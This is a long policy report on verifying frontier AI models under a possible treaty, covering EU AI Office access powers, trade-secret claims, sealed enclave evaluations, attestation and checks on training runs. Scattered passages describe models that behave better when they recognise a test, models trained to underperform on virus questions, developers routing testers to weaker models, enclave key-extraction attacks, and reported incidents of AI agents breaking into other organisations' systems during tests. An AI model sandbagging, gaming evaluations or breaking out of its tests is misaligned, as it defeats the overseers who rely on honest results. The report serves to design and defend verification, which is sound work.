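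This reply is good for weights, architectures and training methods, but weaker for chip counts or the size of a training run that finished months ago, since rivals already learn some of these facts from the press. It also changes the argument, because if the worry is what a rival state would do with the information, the objection is partly about national security, and stricter promises to protect company profits will not answer it. The government also cannot claim that it is merely respecting the company's choice.

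The reply is mostly about who inspects, which the two sides could negotiate. They might use staff from third countries, let each side reject some inspectors, or limit what inspectors send home. METR would be unsuitable as the inspectorate, because China would see it as an American nonprofit that works closely with American companies. But the access those companies have given METR is evidence that they can let in outsiders they trust without losing their secrets.

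### Tests for a credible claim

Inspectors can check a plea of commercial secrecy against the company's and the government's own conduct:

- Has the company kept this information from other outsiders who could misuse it? If a cloud provider with its own AI models already has the records of chip use, the company has little reason to hide a simple count from inspectors.
- Did it guard the information before anyone asked to inspect? Old access lists and confidentiality agreements are better evidence than a label added last week.
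- Do similar companies protect the same thing as strictly? If not, the company should explain what is different about its case.
- Does it object to any inspection, or to copying, publication or a particular inspector? An honest company can usually suggest another way to establish the same fact.
- Has its government already decided who may use or see the model? If so, the government should defend the refusal as its own decision.

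## The EU AI Office's power to demand access, and its duty to keep secrets

AI companies agreed to most of the access that outsiders now have, and they set its limits. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and to test the models itself. The Commission can fine companies that refuse.

The AI Office supervises companies that sell in Europe, not states that have signed a treaty. But its published rules for examining advanced AI are probably the most detailed of any body's. They cover both what officials may see and how they must protect it.

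### From a request to a recall

The EU's AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 53, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that offer such models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex requires this documentation to include, among other things, the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the computation and energy used in training. Developers must therefore already disclose training computation to an outside authority on request, and this is the main figure needed for a treaty limiting training runs. But developers calculate it themselves, and nobody counts their chips to check it.

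Article 53 exempts models that anyone may freely download, use and change, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for this documentation and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The company "shall supply the information requested".

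If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the danger, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A company can therefore often avoid an evaluation by answering questions well. A treaty could also require inspectors to ask questions before testing a model. This order would suit chip counts less well, because visits that don't require suspicion are a better deterrent.

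Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. The 3% cap applies to companies with turnover above 500 million euros. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros.

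The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds documents or access. If refusing carried a lower fine than the violation, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusals, but Article 101 doesn't contain one. Even with equal ceilings, a company that expects an evaluation to end in a recall might still prefer to refuse and pay the fine.

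The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before fining it and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

### What the Commission can order a company to open

Article 92 names only two kinds of access: application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send requests to a model, and source code. Article 2 of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, unspecified "internal access", and access to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission may order every level of access that the company's own employees have. OpenAI's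 pilot with Transluce, by comparison, covers a handful of models and selected documents.

Access to the system's state presumably includes the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Testers could look in those numbers for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, then change the numbers and see whether the model still behaves well. They could not do this with ordinary customer access.

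The list does not mention training data or training logs. It isn't exhaustive, but the access order concerns the finished model, and the AI Office would rely mainly on written requests to learn how the model was trained. These rules would therefore be of little use as a template for a treaty on the size of training runs.

The order must specify the technical means, tools and components, the conditions, and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed, which can decide whether a test is possible. At one answer a minute, a test of 10,000 questions takes almost a week, while at ten answers a second it takes under 17 minutes. A company that wanted to obstruct the testers could give them everything they asked for over a very slow connection, but the regulation forbids any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

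The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the testers' work, where this is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the questions could train its model to pass them. But the same logs might show the company that a tester was copying its weights, and without them it would have trouble proving a theft. A company might accept this from the Commission but would be much less willing to accept it from inspectors nominated by a rival state. Under a treaty, the two sides could keep an encrypted log that neither can open alone, and open it only if the company alleges a leak.

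### Entering the building

Officials have an express right to enter a data centre only under a July 2026 amendment to the Act (Council of the EU, 2026), and that right applies to AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models. Where the same company develops both, the AI Office now supervises the system too. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models.

| | Models | Systems built by the model's own developer |
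|---|---|---|
| Questions | The company must answer | The company may ignore a simple request but must answer a formal decision |
| Access | Interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | The system, with explanations, and the company's books and data |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Business premises in the EU, with police help if needed |
| Pressure on a company that refuses | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros | The same, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income |

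When inspecting premises, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. This is similar to the American warrant procedure for routine chemical inspections.

The daily penalty is a more useful idea for a treaty than a single fine. A rich company can pay a single fine and still refuse access, but a daily penalty adds to what it owes for each day it refuses.

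The power to enter covers only premises "of the operator concerned" inside the EU. Leading developers do much of their training outside the EU, often on chips rented from a cloud provider. A developer that trained a model in a rented data hall in Ireland could argue that the hall was the provider's premises, not its own.

### The people who do the testing

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months.

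The few organisations that know how to test leading models mostly learned by working with the companies that build them. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to weigh those ties for at least a year after the agreements end. The regulation does not automatically disqualify evaluators with such ties, which is probably wise, since Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. An international inspectorate would have even fewer candidates, because its inspectors would also have to be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing.

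A company can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets or whose independence is in serious doubt. This is a better rule than the one that let Iran bar some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, though it depends on both sides regarding the appointing body as fair.

### What the AI Office owes in return

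Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the law, to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 apply these duties to whatever companies hand over, including trade secrets, with Article 55 covering models with systemic risk.

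Experts must have their own security procedures and accept the duty of secrecy in the EU's founding treaties. That duty continues after a person's work for the EU ends, whereas the OPCW's secrecy agreements lapse after five years.

The EU also has to pay for harm that its institutions cause, and a company can sue it directly. In the best-known case of a broken confidence, Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence in 1973 that his employer was breaking competition law. Officials later gave Roche copies of documents that allowed it to identify him as the informant. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses, and blamed Adams for the rest because he had not warned officials of the danger. The case shows that the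 Commission can be careless with a secret, but also that the person it harmed could sue for compensation, which a company with a complaint against the OPCW cannot do.

The duty to delete data would cause problems in a treaty, because inspectors may need to return to old evidence. The IAEA reopened the case of Lavisan-Shian in Tehran about two decades after Iran razed the site, and it could not have done so if it had thrown away its files. The inspected company could keep the sensitive material under the inspectorate's seal, so that the inspectorate held no secrets but could still go back to the evidence.

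#### Secrets inside a case

Secrets are most likely to spread when the Commission accuses a company, because the company has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. The implementing regulation therefore gives the full documents only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not show them to the company that hired them or use them for any other purpose. For three years after the investigation ends, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or one of its competitors.

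The regulation also makes companies justify their secrecy claims, much as Judge Bernal expected xAI to do. The Commission can require a company to mark each passage it considers secret, give reasons for each document, and supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

If the Commission disagrees with a well-prepared confidentiality claim and intends to disclose the material, the company has a week to object. The Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene. This precaution dates from 1986, when the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have shown the chemical company AKZO's documents to a competitor before AKZO could challenge the decision.

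#### Sharing with other governments

Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, without the company's consent, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American developer would probably care a lot about which governments had such agreements. An international inspectorate is not a regulator of another country, so the Commission could probably not pass it an AI company's secrets under this provision. If the EU joined an inspection treaty, it would need to amend the article or rely on the treaty itself to share them.

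### Whether a company can ever refuse

The Act gives companies no right to refuse the AI Office information because it is secret. Articles 91 and 92 make the duty to supply it unconditional, and Article 101 contains no exception for trade secrets. Article 53 preserves a developer's right to protect its trade secrets when it informs other businesses that build on its model, but attaches no such reservation to the duty to inform the AI Office, which comes one line earlier. The drafters evidently considered secrecy in both cases and let companies withhold secrets only from other businesses.

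EU trade secrets law doesn't help a company refuse access either. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities for the authorities' work.

In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) connect the Act to a judgment about credit scores. An Austrian mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which refused to explain the result fully, claiming its method was a trade secret. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company making such a claim must still show the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may learn.

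A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs takes the opposite view, arguing that Article 78 lets regulators ask only for what is "strictly necessary", while companies can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. The post attributes to Article 78 a phrase about not hindering enforcement that the article does not contain, and it appeared a year before the implementing regulation. That regulation lets the Commission disregard secrecy claims that a company fails to support, but only when deciding what to disclose from its own files. It does not speed up a company's first handover of information to the Commission, so the worry about obstruction still has some force.

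A company's most promising objection is that the Commission has asked for a more intrusive form of access than it needs. Suppose officials want to know whether a model helps people culture a dangerous virus. They can probably find out through an interface with the safeguards switched off, so the company could reasonably object that also handing over a copy of the weights was not strictly necessary. To check whether the model on sale is the one they tested, officials might need access to the weights, but a comparison on the company's own machines would be enough.

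EU competition law has already produced such a compromise. In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms, and the company complained that the order would cover documents about its employees' private lives. The president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, did not cancel the request, but he ordered that sensitive personal documents go into a virtual data room, where a small number of officials could examine them with the company's lawyers present. The company, by then called Meta, lost its case in 2023.

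That judgment took almost three years, and an AI model may be obsolete in one. Suing the Commission does not automatically suspend its order, but a judge can suspend it, as one did in part here. A company could therefore get much of the benefit of a refusal by suing. A treaty would need a referee who can settle such disputes within days.

EU courts recognise some grounds for withholding material. A company need not hand over its correspondence with outside lawyers about its defence, or answer questions in a way that would admit a violation. Neither protection depends on the information's commercial value. These protections come from competition cases, and the courts would probably extend them to the AI Act.

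### What the AI Office has done with its powers

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet compel anyone to give it access. OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic were moving more slowly. The first formal requests followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and a law firm's article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

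One set of requests asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models already on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv about these requests but did not name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

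The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the July amendment, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system. Article 91 does not allow this for models, so a developer that ignored the request because of its title would have risked a fine. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* ("Brussels wants more explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks") reports that Virkkunen later said all the companies had replied and the AI Office was studying the answers.

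In October Euronews linked the requests to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. It reported that the AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026). But by Virkkunen's account, the Commission did not send questions specifically about those incidents until 6 November. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

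Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* ("Brussels again questions OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents"), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing. If she is right, even honest companies can make inaccurate declarations, and a treaty that relied on their reports would fail.

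Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during the companies' own tests.

Virkkunen said that formal investigations could come next. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order for source code or weights, or a fine. No developer is publicly known to have invoked commercial secrecy against the AI Office, so no determined refusal has yet tested the plain wording of the Act.

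The first test may also come slowly because the AI Office is short of people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph leaves open whether the AI Office will act at the same pace.

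### How much inspectors of states could copy

Developers comply with the AI Office mainly because they want to sell in Europe. One that refuses access can lose a market of about 450 million people. An international inspectorate would control no market, so comparable pressure could come only from its member states, if they agreed in advance to ban the products of any country that refused inspection or to cut off its supply of chips.

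The Act mainly regulates models placed on the market, so it misses what inspectors under a treaty would most need to see. A government that trained a dangerous model for its own army would never offer it for sale, and the Act excludes models that serve only military purposes. A commercial developer can also keep a model inside the company for months before the AI Office's main powers apply. A treaty's duties would have to apply to chips and training runs, wherever they were, rather than to the sale of a product.

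The EU also has a court that settles disputes over secrets between the Commission and a company. Both obey the Court of Justice because the company has assets in Europe and the Commission is subject to EU law. The United States and China share no such court, and fines could not force either country to accept an arbiter's ruling.

Companies also have less reason to fear the AI Office than a rival state's inspectors. The EU has AI developers of its own, such as the French company Mistral, but few people suspect Commission officials of working for them. A developer can therefore accept the AI Office's demands and refuse a joint American and Chinese inspection team without being hypocritical.

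The written procedure is much easier to transfer. An inspectorate could specify in each order which components it needs and why, require its experts to declare their ties, and make companies justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted copy. None of those rules depends on the EU's market or its courts. They would also leave a record of what the inspectors had offered to do without, which would be the best evidence if a state still refused.

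## Testing a model without handing over its weights

Some tests would require less access than the European Commission can order. The least revealing method is to send the model questions from outside, and the newest is to run the test inside a chip that hides each side's secrets from the other.

### Questions through an interface

An inspector who tests a model through its API sees the answers but not how the model produces them. The company reveals little beyond what a paying customer could get, and limiting the number of questions guards against distillation.

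The company can cheat more easily because it receives the questions as plain text and could train the next version of the model to answer them well. The model can also be trained on the questions by accident, if they end up in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

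The company could also connect the inspector's account to a less capable model than the one it sells. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Inspectors can guard against this by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the results. Suppose the official account answers 40% of 1,000 hard questions correctly and the anonymous accounts answer 70%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so the accounts are almost certainly using different models. This check doesn't work before a model's release, when it has no ordinary customers.

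### Switching off the safeguards

A model that refuses questions about viruses may still be able to answer them. Someone who stole the weights could bypass the refusals and any filters the developer had added, so inspectors need to know what the model can do without these safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, covers the separate question of how easily an outsider can get past the safeguards.

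For this kind of test, the company gives the inspectors a more dangerous product than the one it sells. The answers may also be hazardous, so the inspectorate would have to guard its transcripts carefully. The tests also need to run somewhere secure, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described security changes it had made to its own evaluations and "the work that remains".

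A company could cheat by supplying a weaker model. Inspectors could compare it with the public version on harmless subjects such as algebra, and a large drop would be suspicious. A cleverer company would train the model to do badly only on viruses, which questions about algebra would not reveal. Inspectors could then retrain the model briefly on related material, because an ability that training has only suppressed often comes back quickly, but this requires more access than just asking the model questions.

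### Working on the company's premises

Retraining a model, or examining the numbers it computes while answering, requires software that runs where the weights are. The weights can still stay on the company's machines while inspectors work at a terminal in the same building. Trask and colleagues observe that evaluators who get direct access to a leading model's weights tend to have close ties to its developer, for example as employees.

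The inspectors learn much more this way, including at least the outline of the architecture, which they need to write their programs. They may also overhear other secrets, and a search at the door can't stop them from remembering what they heard.

Because the company controls the computer, it could record every question, load a different model, or display results that no model produced. The inspectors could prevent this by bringing their own computer, but then the company would have to worry that the inspectors' computer was copying the weights.

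### A sealed test, step by step

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an area of a chip designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program running there. Together they let two parties who distrust each other use the same machine.

Suppose a company has a secret model and an inspectorate has 2,000 secret questions about viruses. A sealed test, based on the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, would go as follows:

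1. **Agree on the program.** Both sides review the program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers. They also agree on what it may release, such as a single percentage. They can practise with a dummy model and dummy questions.
2. **Start the enclave.** The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The enclave also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it.
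3. **Check the attestation.** The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. Its signing key comes from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. Each also sends a random number that must appear in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one.
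4. **Load the secrets.** The company encrypts its weights and the inspectorate encrypts its questions, so that only this enclave can unlock them. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
5. **Run the test.** The program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers inside the enclave.
6. **Release the result.** The percentage leaves the enclave, which then shuts down and destroys its keys.

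The company never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them. It could still train the model to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test. The inspectorate would therefore have to write questions that resemble ordinary use.

Agreeing on the program is difficult because the code that runs a model reveals its architecture. Trask and colleagues suggest that the company black out the sensitive parts. Software would check that the hidden code uses only approved operations, such as addition, that cannot send data out of the enclave. Test designers could hide parts of their marking method in the same way.

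The result can also leak secrets. A dishonest inspector could write a marking program that hides pieces of the model in the scores. A whole-number percentage carries less than 7 bits, and the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 8 trillion bits at 8 bits each, so extracting them this way would take more than a trillion tests. But a hundred scores carry about 660 bits, which could describe the main dimensions of an architecture. The company should limit the number of scores and insist on reading any part of the marking program that could encode something in them.

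A fixed test also stops inspectors from following up on a strange answer. Experts looking for unexpected dangers would still want to question the model freely, perhaps on the company's premises. They would use the sealed test for scores that the company must not be able to influence.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights in the enclave during the test match those in use. The enclave can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a simple form of cryptographic commitment, so inspectors can check whether two models have the same weights without seeing either.

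*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the check to customers. In its design, the machines that serve customers also run enclaves, which load a model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the published test result. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to that result. An inspector posing as a customer could check the statement. For a model used only inside the company, inspectors could pick machines in the data centre at random and request a signed statement from each.

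Developers change their models often, however, and even a harmless change alters the fingerprint. Many also compress their models to make them cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues had an enclave compress a model and certify which original the compressed copy came from. But the copy may behave differently from the original. In their trial it scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for an uncompressed version, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could process at once. Inspectors who tested only a compressed copy might therefore underestimate the original. A treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test.

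Even after confirming that the weights match, inspectors would have to test the model with the tools and time it has in normal use. The same model can do more if the company lets it search the web, run programs or spend longer on each problem.

### Trials from 2024 to 2026

The first trial between a government institute and an AI developer used a public model and public data. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, put GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

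Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype the following year with Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave could not use an AI chip, so it produced text about a hundred times more slowly than an ordinary AI chip did. The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown, since it was only about 10% slower than the same number of processor cores without one.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial with a secret commercial model and secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names two evaluators among the partners. AVERI, a nonprofit, used questions from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own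 questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. Google has not published its size, but it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it probably had no more than about 80 billion parameters if each took up one byte. At the same precision, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 35 H100s.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so they saw the answers themselves and not only a score. A company worried about distillation might not agree to share that much in a larger test.

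Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection, and individual builds of the operating system could not be independently reproduced. Google also supplied the cloud computer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement.

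The trial is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can agree to a sealed test of real secrets, but much weaker evidence that the test would stop a developer determined to cheat, because Google controlled so much of the system used to run it.

Legal agreements and code review slowed the trials most. A treaty could deal with much of this before any inspection by approving a standard test program and confidentiality agreement. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

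### How much the sealing costs

Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes time, and the table shows how much sealing slowed several tests. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the tests in *Confidential LLM Inference* at ETH Zurich. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used newer hardware in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they compared sealed and unsealed runs on the same machine.

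| Source | Model | Hardware | Speed lost to sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | Intel processors, no AI chip | Under 10% on one processor, 12–24% across two |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, compressed | Four processor cores, no AI chip | About 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four Nvidia B200s | About 1.5% |
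| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight Nvidia B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training, two models of about 41 and 43 billion | Eight Nvidia B200s | 10–13% |

These results are for well-configured systems. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30–40% with unsuitable software settings or workloads. Trask and colleagues did not measure the slowdown in the Gemini trial but cite Nvidia's figure of under 5%. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models could also reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when sealed.

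A 3% loss is trivial for a test that lasts a few hours, and a company could hardly refuse on that ground. Running every deployed model in an enclave would cost more, because a company that used 100,000 chips to serve customers would need about 3,000 extra chips to make up for the loss.

Homomorphic encryption is a mathematical method of computing on encrypted data without an enclave. It does not depend on a chip's manufacturer, but according to Chrapek and colleagues it can be up to 10,000 times slower, which rules it out for large language models.

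Enclaves have not yet been tested with the largest models. Asad and Grunseid used a single machine with eight chips, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. At one byte per parameter, that machine could hold about half of Kimi K3. A model that does not fit on one machine would have to run across several, and the 2024 trial's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as a next step.

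### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Warhead inspectors faced a similar problem, because the radiation reading that shows whether a container holds plutonium can also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the radiation from a cruise-missile warhead aboard the Slava, a warship in the Black Sea. Few governments would allow this for all their warheads.

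Physicists proposed a solution called an *information barrier*, a closed box containing a detector and a simple computer that analyses the reading and turns on a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for material from dismantled weapons. It would check that a container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They never put the system into use.

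An information barrier built by the host might show a green light whatever is inside the container, and one built by the inspectors might secretly store the reading. Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007 so that both could trust it. Another proposal is to make many identical barriers and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. After the measurement, the host keeps the barrier that was near the warhead, in case it has stored something. An AI company could likewise keep the machine used in a sealed test.

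An AI test is harder to protect than a warhead inspection. The barrier that hides a warhead's design from inspectors can use simple, old electronics that specialists can check part by part, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Both sides also know what the warhead detector measures, but an AI enclave must hide the inspector's questions from the company as well as the company's model from the inspector.

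### When one side makes or holds the chip

The main objection to sealed tests is that they depend on hardware that one side may control. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against its user. Commercial customers can usually accept that risk. But Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, as are the largest cloud providers. If the US government could persuade or compel a manufacturer to certify a false chip, China would have no reliable way to find out.

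Whoever holds the machine can also attack it physically. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. In some cases they obtained the attestation keys, which they could also use to defeat Nvidia's protections. An attacker with those keys could make an unsealed machine look sealed. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Scher and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

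If the inspectorate holds the machine, an attack on its secure enclave could expose the company's weights. If the company holds it, the weights stay in its building and the main risk falls on the inspectorate, because the company might read the questions or forge the result. A company that fears for its weights can ask to host the test on a machine cut off from the internet. If the inspectorate agrees, the weakness of today's enclaves is no longer a good reason to refuse inspection.

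The inspectorate would then need other protection against tampering. Inspectors could watch the machine throughout the test and keep the questions secret until they had checked the machine. They could also choose the machine at random from the company's stock, so that to cheat, the company would have to tamper with many machines in advance.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a government can rely on the result from whichever maker it trusts. China might accept a result from a Chinese chip that agreed with one from an American chip. But breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the secrets inside. This matters less to a company that hosts all of them, but it makes the inspector's test questions easier to steal.

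Baker and colleagues propose longer-term answers:

- Specialists could scan finished chips and check that they match their published designs.
- Chip makers could adopt security designs that experts from all sides have examined.
- Both sides could guard a small computing cluster together.
- A tamper-proof case could protect the servers.

The joint cluster would be the fairest arrangement, but the company would have to send its encrypted weights there, which would be riskier for it than hosting the test itself.

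Another option is a separate device beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that would show that the test was run on the right model and reveal only the result. The two sides could design it for security instead of relying on a commercial chip, and its case could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that a separate component could also avoid slowing the AI chip, but warns that a trusted report from one chip may give auditors too little information about a model that runs on many.

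Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of such a device could probably be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable devices among the unsolved problems. Until such devices exist, the most practical sealed test for a rival state's inspectors is probably one held on the company's premises with the inspectors in the room.

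## Checking a training run without seeing its code or data

A sealed test can show what a finished model can do, but not how much computing the company used to train it. In principle, the company can prove that amount without showing inspectors its code or data. It commits to a fixed set of records in advance, and a computer trusted by both sides repeats parts of the run that the inspectorate picks at random. Measurements of network traffic and electricity use help show that the records are complete.

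### Fixing the records in advance

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, like the fingerprint of the weights in a sealed test. Companies usually make one with a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a code of, say, 32 bytes. *Network Traffic Hashing*, lab notes from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, explains that the same file always gives the same code, nobody can work back from the code to the file, and two different files almost never share a code. If a company hands over the code and later swaps the file, the new file won't match the code.

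Short or predictable files need extra protection. If a company committed only to its number of chips, a rival could hash every number up to a million and see which one gave the same code. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

A company can also commit to a large collection of data with a single code. It hashes every document, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains. To prove later that a document belonged to the collection, it reveals that document and one neighbouring code at each level. For a billion documents, it reveals 30 codes, which total less than a kilobyte, and the other documents stay hidden.

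### Repeating random pieces of the run

The following procedure combines several proposals. A training *step* is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of data.

1. **Commit before training.** The company sends the inspectorate commitments to its training data, its code and the random weights from which the run starts.
2. **Commit during training.** At regular intervals the company saves a snapshot of the weights and commits to it, along with a record of the data used since the last one.
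3. **Pick segments.** A segment is the stretch between two snapshots. Once the commitments are in place, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. **Load the files.** The company puts the starting snapshot, the data and the code for each chosen segment into the trusted computer, which checks them against the commitments.
5. **Recompute.** The computer repeats the segment and compares the weights it gets with the next snapshot.
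6. **Release the verdict.** Only "match" or "no match" leaves the computer.

The company has to commit to its records before the inspectors name the segments. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest.

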